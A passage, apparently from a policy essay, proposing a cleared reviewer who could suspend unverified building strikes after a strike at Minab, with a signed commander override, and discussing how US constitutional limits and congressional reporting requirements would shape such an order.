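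Interim suspension is the hardest part to transfer, because a commander may lose soldiers while waiting for permission to act. But after Minab, a reviewer with security clearance could have let the campaign continue and issued an order suspending only strikes on buildings whose target records nobody had checked against recent satellite images. Commanders could have kept the power to override the order for an urgent target if they signed a record of their reasons. The order could have stayed secret so that the enemy could not exploit it.

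In the United States, such an order from an independent board would probably conflict with the president's constitutional command of the armed forces, and the president might fire the board's members. Congress could more safely require the defense secretary to answer an urgent warning in writing within 24 hours and send a copy to its armed services committees.
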